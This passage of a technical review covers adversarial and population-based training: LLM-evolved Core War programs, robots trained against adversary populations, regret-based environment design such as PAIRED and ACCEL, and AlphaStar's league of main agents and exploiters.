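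In a battle, N programs compete for N points, which are spread evenly over 80,000 steps. The programs still alive at each step share that step's points. If one of two programs dies halfway through, it earns 0.5 points and the survivor earns 1.5. A program can therefore raise its score both by surviving and by killing its rivals early.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied 283 of them (96.3%), but each specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The collective figure is less impressive than it looks, because ten programs with a 27.9% success rate would together cover 96% of opponents if their successes were independent. A user would also have to know the opponent in advance to pick the right specialist. Still, evolution helped, since a program the language model wrote in one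 attempt beat only 1.7% of the human programs.

### What changed over the rounds

In the multi-round experiment, Kumar and colleagues started a separate run against each of 96 human-written programs. They also varied how many past champions counted as opponents, from only the latest to as many as ten. They tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human-written programs and defined generality as the share that a champion beat or tied.

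Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. One of the best programs beat 80% of the 317 test programs and beat or tied 84.5%. Selection did not use the test programs, except perhaps the starting opponent, which could change a score by only 0.3 percentage points.

Even the runs with only one past opponent began every round with all the earlier champions in the archive, as possible parents. The rise in these runs therefore doesn't by itself show that a hall of fame is unnecessary, because they had a store of past programs, though they didn't use it for tests.

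The stored opponents reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With ten past opponents instead of one, the count fell by 77%. Some cycles remained, so champions did not always beat their predecessors. If they had, the newest of any three would have beaten the other two. One likely reason is that champions trained in battles with many programs at once, where a program can survive because its rivals kill one another, while the count used one-on-one battles.

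Keeping a variety of programs within each round also helped. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, which kept only the best program, the search did significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

The 96 runs also became more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its list of scores against the human programs, and the variance of these lists across runs fell over the rounds. Within each run, behaviour also changed less from round to round. This is partly automatic, because an eleventh opponent changes the mix much less than a second one does. The convergence between separate runs is harder to explain this way, but it was weak. It was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of the number of rounds reducing the variance by about the same amount, and it appeared only in averages over many runs.

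The source code did not converge. Kumar and colleagues compared programs using a text embedding, which turns each program into a list of numbers. A simple linear model based on these numbers explained 44% of the variation in generality, so the embeddings carry some information about what the programs do. In *Digital Red Queen*, its summary of the work, Sakana AI compares the result to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

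### Mixing language models

All 96 runs used the same language model, so its biases limit which kinds of program are likely to appear. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) ran the Digital Red Queen procedure on four computers at once, with a different model on each: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, the computers exchanged champions. A received champion became an opponent and could also fill an empty cell in the local archive. For comparison, they also ran four copies of one model and a single model alone. Every arrangement made about 250 model calls per round in total.

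The mixed group's combined archive filled 80.6% of its cells, compared with 59.0% for four copies of one model and 63.0% for one model alone. Donaghy and Rastogi also summed the fitness of all the programs in each archive, which gave 45.90, 29.85 and 20.46, respectively.

The difference in total fitness between the groups and the single model may be partly an artefact of the scoring. A sole survivor can earn up to N points in a battle of N programs, and the groups had more opponents because they exchanged champions. The mixed and single-model groups exchanged the same number of champions, so comparing them is fairer. Most of the mixed group's lead over the single-model group came from filling more cells. However, in the caption to a graph of these totals, Donaghy and Rastogi put the single-model group ahead, which contradicts the figures above.

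They also tested champions against human-written programs that were not used in the search. The table gives the highest share of these programs that each model's champions beat or tied.

| Model | In the mixed group | In a group of four copies | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 53.8% | 65.0% |

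The mixed group came first for all four models, but the evidence is weak. The averages and their spreads are consistent with a test set of only 20 programs and at most four runs per condition. For Sonnet, the mixed group led four copies of Sonnet by 2.5 points, which would be an average of half a program out of 20.

Donaghy and Rastogi conclude that the gain comes from diversity among the models, but it could also come from access to a stronger model. Sonnet had the best score on its own and gained the least from being in the mixed group rather than a group of four copies of itself, while Haiku gained the most. Haiku may have done better simply because it could build on Sonnet's champions. Comparing the mixed group with a group of four different models of equal strength could help separate the two explanations.

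### Is convergence a strength?

If runs that start from different opponents arrive at similar behaviour, that behaviour probably doesn't depend on one lucky starting point. The similarity is also evidence that the champions have learned something about Core War in general. Programs that spawned many processes tended to do best. An opponent has to stop every process to kill such a program.

But the score lists that became more alike include defeats as well as victories. If the champions all lose to the same opponents, a collection of them offers little more protection than a single champion, just as an archive of gaits offers little more protection than a single gait if they all depend on the same leg.

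The fall in variance doesn't show whether the champions lose to the same opponents. Some of the fall may follow from rising generality alone. If every run beats a given opponent half the time, the variance of the result (counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 80% it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, even if the remaining losses are unrelated. A direct test would check whether champions from different runs lose to the same human programs more often than chance predicts.

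It is also unclear how much of the convergence comes from Core War and how much from GPT-4.1 mini. Donaghy and Rastogi's results suggest that the language model matters. In the mixed group, 42 to 48% of the champions a model received filled cells that were empty in its own archive. When all the champions came from copies of the same model, the figure was 9 to 14% for three of the four models. Different models seem to explore different kinds of program, at least over the rounds of this experiment. The case for a general solution would be much stronger if runs with different models also converged on the same scores against human opponents.

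### What the human programs can show

A fixed set of human-written programs gives co-evolution an outside standard. A champion's fitness depends on its current opponents, so fitness alone can't reveal cycling or forgetting. If later champions beat fewer of the human programs, that would reveal the problem. The set also contains ideas that may never have appeared in the language model's own programs.

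An average over the set still depends on which programs people published. If the set has many versions of one popular design, a champion that beats that design will seem more general than it is. Ties also count toward generality, though they added only about four points for the program that beat 80%.

The human programs were not written to beat these champions. The program that beat or tied 84.5% of them still lost to 49, and an opponent who could choose among the 317 would pick one of those. New opponents could be even harder to beat, as Lanctot and colleagues found when they trained learners to beat particular rock-paper-scissors programs. Kumar and colleagues could test this in Core War by freezing a late champion and running the single-opponent search from their first experiment against it, as they did against each of the 294 human programs. If a thousand rewrites usually produced a winner,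 the champion would be general against the human programs but easy to beat with a program evolved against it.

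## Simulated robots trained against many adversaries and many terrains

Unlike a Core War program, which has to survive other programs, a walking robot mostly has to cope with physical conditions such as a slippery floor, a heavier load or a gust of wind. Robust reinforcement learning treats these disturbances as moves by an opponent. A second neural network, the adversary, disturbs the robot during training and receives the negative of the robot's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, no disturbance available to the adversary can push the robot's average reward below the equilibrium value.

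### A wind that always blows from the north

Training against one adversary can leave a robot worse off. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east. If the adversary always sends wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, the robot still leans and may fall.

Suppose the wind w is 1 when it blows from the north, −1 when it blows from the south and 0 when the air is calm. The robot's lean x ranges from 1 (north) to −1 (south), and its loss is (w − x)².

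| | North wind | Calm | South wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning north | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Upright | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Leaning is perfect against the north wind alone, but worse than standing upright in the other two conditions. If the adversary keeps learning, it switches to a south wind, the robot leans south, and the two start cycling between north and south. With two adversaries, one on each side, the average loss is ½(1 − x)² + ½(−1 − x)² = 1 + x², which is lowest when the robot stands upright.

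A single adversary that acts at random helps little. Adversary policies usually draw each action independently from a normal distribution, so the gusts they produce cancel out over time, and the robot never experiences a strong wind that keeps blowing from one side.

### From one adversary to several

With one adversary, training looks for

max over θ, min over φ: E[ Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ + α × bₜ) ]

Here θ and φ are the weights of the robot's and the adversary's networks. At step t, sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the robot's action and bₜ is the adversary's, which α scales. The reward is r, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With n adversaries, the objective becomes

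max over θ, min over φ₁, …, φₙ: average over i of E[ Σ γᵗ × r(sₜ, aₜ + α × bₜⁱ) ]

The algorithm of Vinitsky and colleagues works as follows:

1. Give the robot and all n adversaries random starting weights.
2. For each run, pick one adversary at random and let it disturb the robot until the run ends.
3. After a batch of runs, update the robot using all of them, and update each adversary using only the runs it took part in.
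4. Return to step 2.

The reward does not encourage the adversaries to differ. Their variety comes from random starting weights, chance during training, and the robot's own behavior. When the robot leans against one adversary, a push from the opposite side becomes more effective, so other adversaries learn to push from there.

### Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. They compared populations of three and five adversaries with a single adversary, no adversary, and domain randomization, which draws new physical settings at random for each training run. They trained with each method ten times, using different random seeds.

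They chose hyperparameters by testing the robots with altered torso mass and overall friction. The held-out test used eight new combinations, in which some parts of the robot or the floor had the highest friction and the rest had the lowest. The table gives average scores on this test.

| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
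| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries worked clearly better than training against a single adversary on Hopper and moderately better on Half-Cheetah, but made almost no difference on Ant. The adversaries could only add to the robot's actions, so they could not reproduce every change in mass or friction.

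On Hopper, training against three adversaries and training with domain randomization produced nearly equal average scores but very different worst cases. The robots trained against three adversaries scored 2,080 to 2,240 on five of the eight tests and only about 600 on the other three, while those trained with domain randomization scored 1,560 to 1,710 on all eight. Domain randomization is the better choice here for a developer who cares about the worst case.

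On Half-Cheetah, domain randomization did worse than no preparation. The robot had trained with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 of the normal value, and it became good on slippery ground but worse on everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. Domain randomization therefore depends on someone choosing a good range. Training against adversaries doesn't require this choice, but someone still has to set the adversaries' strength.

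Another test replaced each robot's adversaries with adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against their own but far worse against the replacements, while robots trained against three did well against both. The three may have been weaker opponents, though the scores under changed physics suggest that part of the gain is real. The replacements had never trained against the robot they met, so an attacker trained against the finished policy, as in later work on Go programs and language models, would be a harder test.

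When the total amount of training stays the same, adding adversaries leaves less training for each one. Each update used 100,000 simulation steps, so three adversaries got about 33,000 steps each, and eleven would get about 9,000. Hopper's held-out score rose with up to three adversaries and tended to fall with more. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the robot learns to exploit undertrained adversaries, but they did not isolate this cause.

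### POET's paired terrains and walkers

An adversary that pushes on a robot's joints cannot build a staircase. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, evolved the terrain itself. POET keeps up to 20 pairs, each made of one obstacle course and one two-legged walker. A few numbers describe each course, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and its roughness. POET starts with flat ground and repeats three operations:

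- It mutates courses whose walkers score at least 200. It keeps a new course only if its starting walker scores between 50 and 300 there, and it favours courses unlike earlier ones.
- It improves each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
- It tries each walker on the other courses and replaces the resident if a visitor does better.

The last operation, transfer, can help a walker overcome a bad habit. In one run, the walker on flat ground shuffled on its knees. A copy placed among small stumps eventually learned to stand up and jump, and POET moved this walker back to the flat course. It scored 349 there, while the kneeling walker scored only 309 with the same amount of training. About half of the roughly 19,000 replacement attempts in each run succeeded. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

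Training a new walker directly on POET's courses failed. On three of them, the best of five attempts scored between 14 and 40, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers had learned to stop before the first obstacle, because a fall carried a 100-point penalty. This comparison favours POET, since Wang and colleagues chose the courses from those POET had already solved. POET can also abandon a course that proves too hard, which a developer with a particular course in mind cannot do.

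POET also produces specialists. Each walker trains on one course at a time, with the obstacles in fixed positions, so the walkers together cover many terrains, but an individual walker may not be robust.

### Why failure is the wrong thing to maximize

POET's lower limit of 50 points excludes courses that are too hard to teach the walker anything. An adversary that is rewarded for every failure, with no limits on what it can build, will produce such courses. In a maze, for example, it can wall off the goal, so that the agent gets no useful feedback whatever it does. Vinitsky and colleagues kept their adversary from making the task too hard by limiting its push to a quarter of the robot's maximum action.

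Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a Hopper robot against an adversary without such a limit. When the adversary became as strong as the robot, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. They also trained agents in mazes against a population of adversaries rewarded for making the agents fail. These agents solved mazes of about the same length as agents trained on random levels did, so using a population did not make up for the adversaries' wrong objective.

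Their alternative was to maximize regret:

regret of a policy on a level = best achievable score on that level − the policy's score there

An impossible level has little regret, because even the best policy fails on it. In one example, an agent can choose among three policies on three levels. The best achievable scores are 100 in the open room, 70 in the maze and 0 in the sealed room, where the goal is unreachable.

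| Policy | Open room | Maze | Sealed room | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Walk straight ahead | 100 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 72 |
| Explore | 80 | 70 | −10 | −10 | 20 |

Standing still has the best worst-case score, although it never reaches a goal. Average scores on random levels can also favor the wrong policy. If 90% of the levels are open rooms and the rest are split evenly between mazes and sealed rooms, walking straight averages 89.8 and exploring averages only 75. Minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, selects exploring.

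A regret-maximizing adversary also presents environments in a sensible order. Against an agent that stands still, it picks the open room, where regret is 100. Once the agent walks straight ahead, it picks the maze, where regret is 72, over the sealed room, where regret is 2.

The best achievable score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent called the antagonist. The adversary builds a level, both agents attempt it several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the first agent's average. The adversary and the antagonist train to raise this number, while the first agent trains to lower it.

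PAIRED's agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth not used in training in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for failure-maximizing training and 0% for training on random levels. On another difficult maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

### What the guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues proved that the first agent minimizes its largest regret if the two agents and the adversary are in a Nash equilibrium and if the antagonist and the adversary together form a best response to the first agent.

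A policy that minimizes its largest regret also succeeds on every solvable level, if three further conditions hold:

- Some single policy succeeds on every solvable level.
- Every score is clearly a success or clearly a failure.
- The gap between the lowest success and the highest failure is larger than the spread of scores within either group.

The example meets these conditions. Successes score from 70 to 100 and failures from −10 to 0, so the gap is 70 and the spreads are 30 and 10. Exploring gives less than 70 points of regret on every level, while failing on a solvable level gives at least 70. A policy that fails on a solvable level therefore can't have the smallest maximum regret.

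The second condition excludes policies that succeed only some of the time. For example, an agent that walks straight ahead in 22% of its runs and explores in the rest has a maximum regret of about 15.8, which is lower than the 20 for always exploring. But it fails in the maze 22% of the time.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium, and reaching the lowest possible maximum regret can cause problems too. Some levels have regret that no policy can remove without doing worse on other levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the adversary then keeps choosing those levels, and learning stops even if the agent could still improve on others. Its refined objective lets learning continue.

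### ACCEL breeds levels

PAIRED's adversary is hard to train because it places dozens of blocks before it receives a single score. Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead of training an adversary to design them. It stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds mutation. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random edits, such as moving a block, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high enough. ACCEL therefore evolves a population of levels, with estimated regret as their fitness, and trains a single agent on all of them.

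Agents trained this way solved 53% of mazes far larger than those in training, compared with 25% for PLR. On random two-legged walking courses that met POET's criteria for its hardest category, ACCEL's agents succeeded 12% of the time and PLR's 1%. ACCEL's agents did poorly on six courses recreated from ones that POET's specialists had solved, so the general agents did not match the specialists there. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL's components and found that, on the walking task, starting with simple levels mattered more than editing levels.

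### Measuring regret without knowing the best score

ACCEL and PLR estimate regret from the agent's predictions. A common estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better the agent does than it predicted, counting moments when it does worse as zero. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with success rates on 2,500 navigation levels. The estimates tended to rise with the success rate, so the methods often selected levels that the agent had already mastered. In navigation with several robots, the methods did no better than training on random levels.

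The problem was how regret was estimated, rather than regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues approximated true regret by scoring levels by failure rate and using only levels known to be solvable, and training worked well. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score favoured them and training went badly. They proposed learnability as a practical alternative, defined as p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves.

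Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that agents usually do worse on hard levels than they predicted, and that positive value loss ignores these shortfalls. Their estimate of regret compares the agent's most optimistic forecast over a stretch of play with what followed. They also built levels piece by piece as the agent explored, so the generator received feedback along the way. This worked best in large mazes where some goals lay behind locked doors, because random generation rarely produced useful levels there.

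To avoid impossible levels, Mead and colleagues gave a score of zero to any level the agent had never solved. Scoring levels by learnability has the same effect. Both rules also discard solvable levels that are still slightly too hard for the agent.

Language models now generate environments too, so scoring them well matters more. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects training environments by learnability, because computing exact regret would require knowing the best policy for each one. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, and the two co-evolve in a zero-sum game.

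Regret may also help when an agent has learned the wrong goal. If the intended goal and a similar one lead to the same behaviour on nearly all training levels, random sampling rarely exposes the difference. The few levels that do expose it have high regret, so an adversary should make them more common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests this idea with PLR and ACCEL.

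### Easy random levels are a strong rival

Much of the early evidence came from mazes and a two-dimensional walker. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs of each. The table shows success rates for two of the robots on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on held-out terrain such as stairs and trenches.

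| Training | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random levels, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Gradual terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Random levels shrunk to a tenth of full difficulty matched or beat the regret-based methods on random terrain. This suggests that some of ACCEL's advantage over ordinary random levels comes from its easy start. On held-out terrain, however, both ACCEL and the gradual curriculum beat easy random levels, so choosing levels more carefully still helped. The gradual curriculum, a standard method in robotics, doesn't use a regret estimate. It moves to harder terrain when at least half of the robots on a level succeed, and to easier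 terrain when they don't walk far enough.

No method performed best in every case. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, a variant of PAIRED had the best held-out score, 23.2%, compared with 9.9% for training on full-range random levels. Gilewicz and colleagues used one learning algorithm throughout, so the rankings could change with another.

### How much variation to apply

A badly chosen range of friction harmed Half-Cheetah, and training on the full range of terrain held back most of the four-legged robots. How often conditions change also matters. In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) evolved networks to balance two poles on a moving cart, varying the slope, friction and starting position between trials. They either kept the same set of trial conditions throughout evolution, replaced it every generation, or replaced it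 every 100 generations.

They then tested the evolved agents on 1,000 random conditions and recorded the average number of time steps, out of 1,000, that each agent kept the poles up. The table gives the best setting they found for each schedule.

| Trial conditions | Trials per agent | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never replaced | 200 | 659 |
| Replaced every generation | 25 | 710 |
| Replaced every 100 generations | 25 | 760 |

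Running more trials only partly offset the disadvantage of fixed conditions. Under a fixed computing budget, going from 200 to 300 trials lowered the score because each agent took longer to evaluate, leaving time for fewer generations. The intermediate schedule also performed best when every schedule had 5,000 generations, so computing time does not fully explain its advantage. Results for intervals from 10 to 200 generations did not differ significantly.

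Milano and colleagues looked for unusually helpful sets of conditions that might explain the advantage and found none. They propose that new conditions let different mutations succeed, while a stable period gives selection time to build on them. Agents under the intermediate schedule changed most over the generations, in both genes and behaviour, and the amount of change correlated with performance at about 0.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because a population that keeps finding improvements will also change more.

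## A league of StarCraft players

In StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, the opponent has the same abilities as the agent, whereas the adversaries that disturbed Hopper and Half-Cheetah could do little except push. Both players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step an agent has roughly 10²⁶ actions to choose from. In 2019 AlphaStar, an agent built by the AI company DeepMind, reached the top league of human players. DeepMind trained it against a growing population of past versions and of agents that searched for weaknesses.

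### Self-play and fictitious play

StarCraft units can counter one another in a circle. In an example from DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), stalkers can shoot down void rays, immortals beat stalkers, and void rays beat immortals, which can't attack flying units. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through these units forever. It can also forget how to beat void rays once its opponents stop building them. DeepMind adds that some strategies improve faster with practice than others, so the agent may underrate a slow one and drop it before learning to play it well.

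Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, trains an agent against all its past policies, weighted equally. Suppose stalkers always beat void rays, immortals always beat stalkers, and void rays always beat immortals. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and the agent starts with void rays. In simple self-play, the latest policy loses every game to the army that counters it. In fictitious play, if the agent switches armies whenever two are equally good, its first nine policies are one with void rays, two with stalkers, three with immortals and three more with void rays. An opponent can gain at most 1/9 of a point per game on average against a player who picks one of these nine at random. After 99 policies, the most it can gain is 1/99 of a point.

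The individual policies still cycle, and only their mixture approaches equilibrium, so a developer who deploys just the latest policy doesn't get this protection. The guarantee also assumes a two-player zero-sum game and exact best responses, but reinforcement learning finds only approximate ones.

### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more general scheme, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An oracle in this sense is any procedure that returns a best response. With two players, PSRO works as follows:

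1. Start with one policy for each player, which acts at random.
2. Play the stored policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn in those proportions.
5. Add the new policies to the store and return to step 2.

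Because the stored policies are frozen, the learner can treat them as part of the environment, and any reinforcement learning method can do step 4. The rule in step 3 determines the kind of training. PSRO becomes simple self-play if all the weight goes to the newest policy, and fictitious play if every policy has equal weight. Commonly, the weights come from a Nash equilibrium of the table. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes AlphaStar's league as another variant of the same algorithm with its own rules for picking opponents. Hennes and colleagues' system is also a form of PSRO, in which a language model does step 4 by writing game-playing code.

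Suppose the store holds 99 weak policies and one strong policy that beats them all. Fictitious play would spend 99% of its games on the weak ones, whereas the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strong one. Training only against the strong policy could lead to forgetting, but the table shows when this happens. If the next policy beats the strong one but loses to a weak one, the three form a cycle, and the weak policy regains weight when PSRO solves the table again. The drawback is the number of games needed to fill in the table. With 100 policies for each player, there are 10,000 pairings, and each needs enough games for a reliable average.

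### The spinning top

The number of policies a population needs depends on how many ways there are to play at a given level of skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, where many flawed styles counter one another. It narrows again toward the best play.

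Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the middle can be extremely wide. Their proof constructs a set of numbered strategies. Each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its number, reads its opponent's number, looks up in a fixed list which of them should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, the list can contain about 2ⁿ strategies arranged in any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. This gives 47 strategies in noughts and crosses and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go, where the players can signal by placing stones on their own halves of the board. Nobody would play like this, but the construction shows that some cycles are too large for a learner to escape by meeting every strategy in them.

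A population helps because it can cover the strategies at one skill level at a time. If three equally skilled strategies beat each other in a circle, each averages zero against an equal mixture of all three, so a policy that does better must come from a higher level. The population needs many strategies to cover the middle levels and fewer near the top. Starting from imitation of skilled humans should therefore reduce the number needed, because training then begins above the levels with the most strategies.

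To test the idea, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 game-playing programs for each of several simple games, mostly by varying how deeply the programs searched ahead. They then simulated learning with populations of different sizes, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which varied between games, reached the best program in almost every case. A single agent was enough in an artificial game with a strict ranking, while no population size was enough in one where programs beat each other only in cycles.

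This only partly supports the account. Sampling programs by search depth builds a ranking of skill into the data, and the sample leaves out most of the odd strategies that the proof relies on. A developer also can't calculate the critical size for a game like StarCraft without practically solving it. The simplest version of the model assumes that every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy below it. In the more realistic version, only the best mixture at one level is guaranteed to do at least as well as any mixture at a lower one, so a strong policy can still lose to a much weaker specialist of the kind AlphaStar's league produced by design.

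### Main agents and exploiters

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. This network was better than 84% of players, and every agent in the league started from a copy of it. Reinforcement learning alone would have struggled to find new strategies. For example, a policy that is good with ground units plays flying units badly when it first tries them, so it loses and learns to return to ground units. The training therefore penalized agents for moving away from human play, and sometimes rewarded main agents for following the build order of a particular human game.

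The league had twelve learners. Each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg) had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players | At regular intervals | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or often their past versions while it wins under 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | After every copy |
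| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after a time limit | 25% chance after each copy |

DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise. A friend who used the same early attack in every game would do poorly in a tournament but would expose a weak defence. A main exploiter likewise only has to beat the current main agents, and its strategy may be useless against any other opponent. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can counter.

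Resets encourage the exploiters to look for new attacks. Without resets, an exploiter would tend to keep refining its old attack or become another all-round player. A reset doesn't lose the old attack, because a frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the league and the main agents keep playing against it. Over 44 days, the twelve learners produced almost 900 frozen players, each a possible opponent.

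### Choosing whom to play

With hundreds of frozen players, an agent that chose opponents evenly would spend most of its time beating old versions that have nothing left to teach it. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same complaint about training drones, and adds that opponents who are far too strong are also a waste. Vinyals and colleagues' remedy was prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the agent's win rate against a stored player, that player's chance of selection is proportional to

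(1 − x)ᵖ

where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and three opponents, against whom the agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of games. The weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each by 0.90 gives the shares in the table. The last column uses an alternative weight, x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. It is the same formula as the learnability score for choosing mazes.

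| Agent's win rate | Equal sampling | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The league used x(1 − x) for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, since constant defeats provide little to learn from.

Prioritizing matters most for rare weaknesses. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 99 stored players but only 20% against one exploiter. With equal sampling, the exploiter would appear in 1% of games, and fixing the weakness would raise the agent's average win rate by less than one percentage point. With squared weights, the exploiter appears in 72% of games at first, and its share falls as the agent learns to win more often against it.

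This rule gives zero weight to an opponent the agent always beats, so the agent could forget how to beat it and still never play it again. The league therefore ran separate evaluation games to keep the win rates up to date. Main agents played 50% of their games against prioritized opponents from the whole league and 35% in self-play. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat.

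### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the league in shorter runs on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. They rated the main agents by Elo, where a higher number means a higher expected win rate. They also compared whole leagues by relative population performance, the expected result when two leagues each play their equilibrium mixture of players.

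| League | Elo of main agents | Whole-league score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The gain of 284 Elo points corresponds to winning about 70% of games against the version without exploiters. The whole-league score rose even more, which makes sense because exploiters add strategies that main agents would not produce alone. But the score is based only on opponents in the leagues, so it can't reveal a weakness that no exploiter found. The Elo test is also biased toward leagues with exploiters. Its opponents included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, along with 20 early main agents and 17 agents that followed chosen human strategies.

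A second comparison varied how main agents chose their opponents, without any exploiters. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1519, far above fictitious self-play with equal sampling (1143) or prioritized sampling (1273), but it led to more forgetting. Vinyals and colleagues measured each agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, which averaged 46% for self-play and 69 to 71% for the other methods. An agent can therefore have a high Elo despite forgetting, and a method that limits forgetting may learn slowly. An even mix of self-play and prioritized sampling had the highest Elo, 1540, and also avoided most of the forgetting.

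Human data mattered more than any choice of opponents. Without it, the agent's Elo was 149. Starting from the imitation network raised it to 1020, adding the penalty for leaving human play raised it to 1400, and adding the rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1540. This agrees with the spinning-top account, in which a learner that starts high up avoids the widest levels. A simpler explanation is that an agent that begins with no knowledge of StarCraft may never find a sensible strategy.

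The full league's results support the spinning top more directly. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but if main agents made up a quarter of the players, about one in 64 of all possible groups of three would contain only main agents, compared with about one in 15,000 of the cycles. Among the main agents, newer versions reliably beat older ones.

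The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, and they also saw the main agents improve against the agents with chosen human strategies. But the exploiters would also have become less successful if they had got worse at finding the remaining weaknesses.

### Anonymous games on Battle.net

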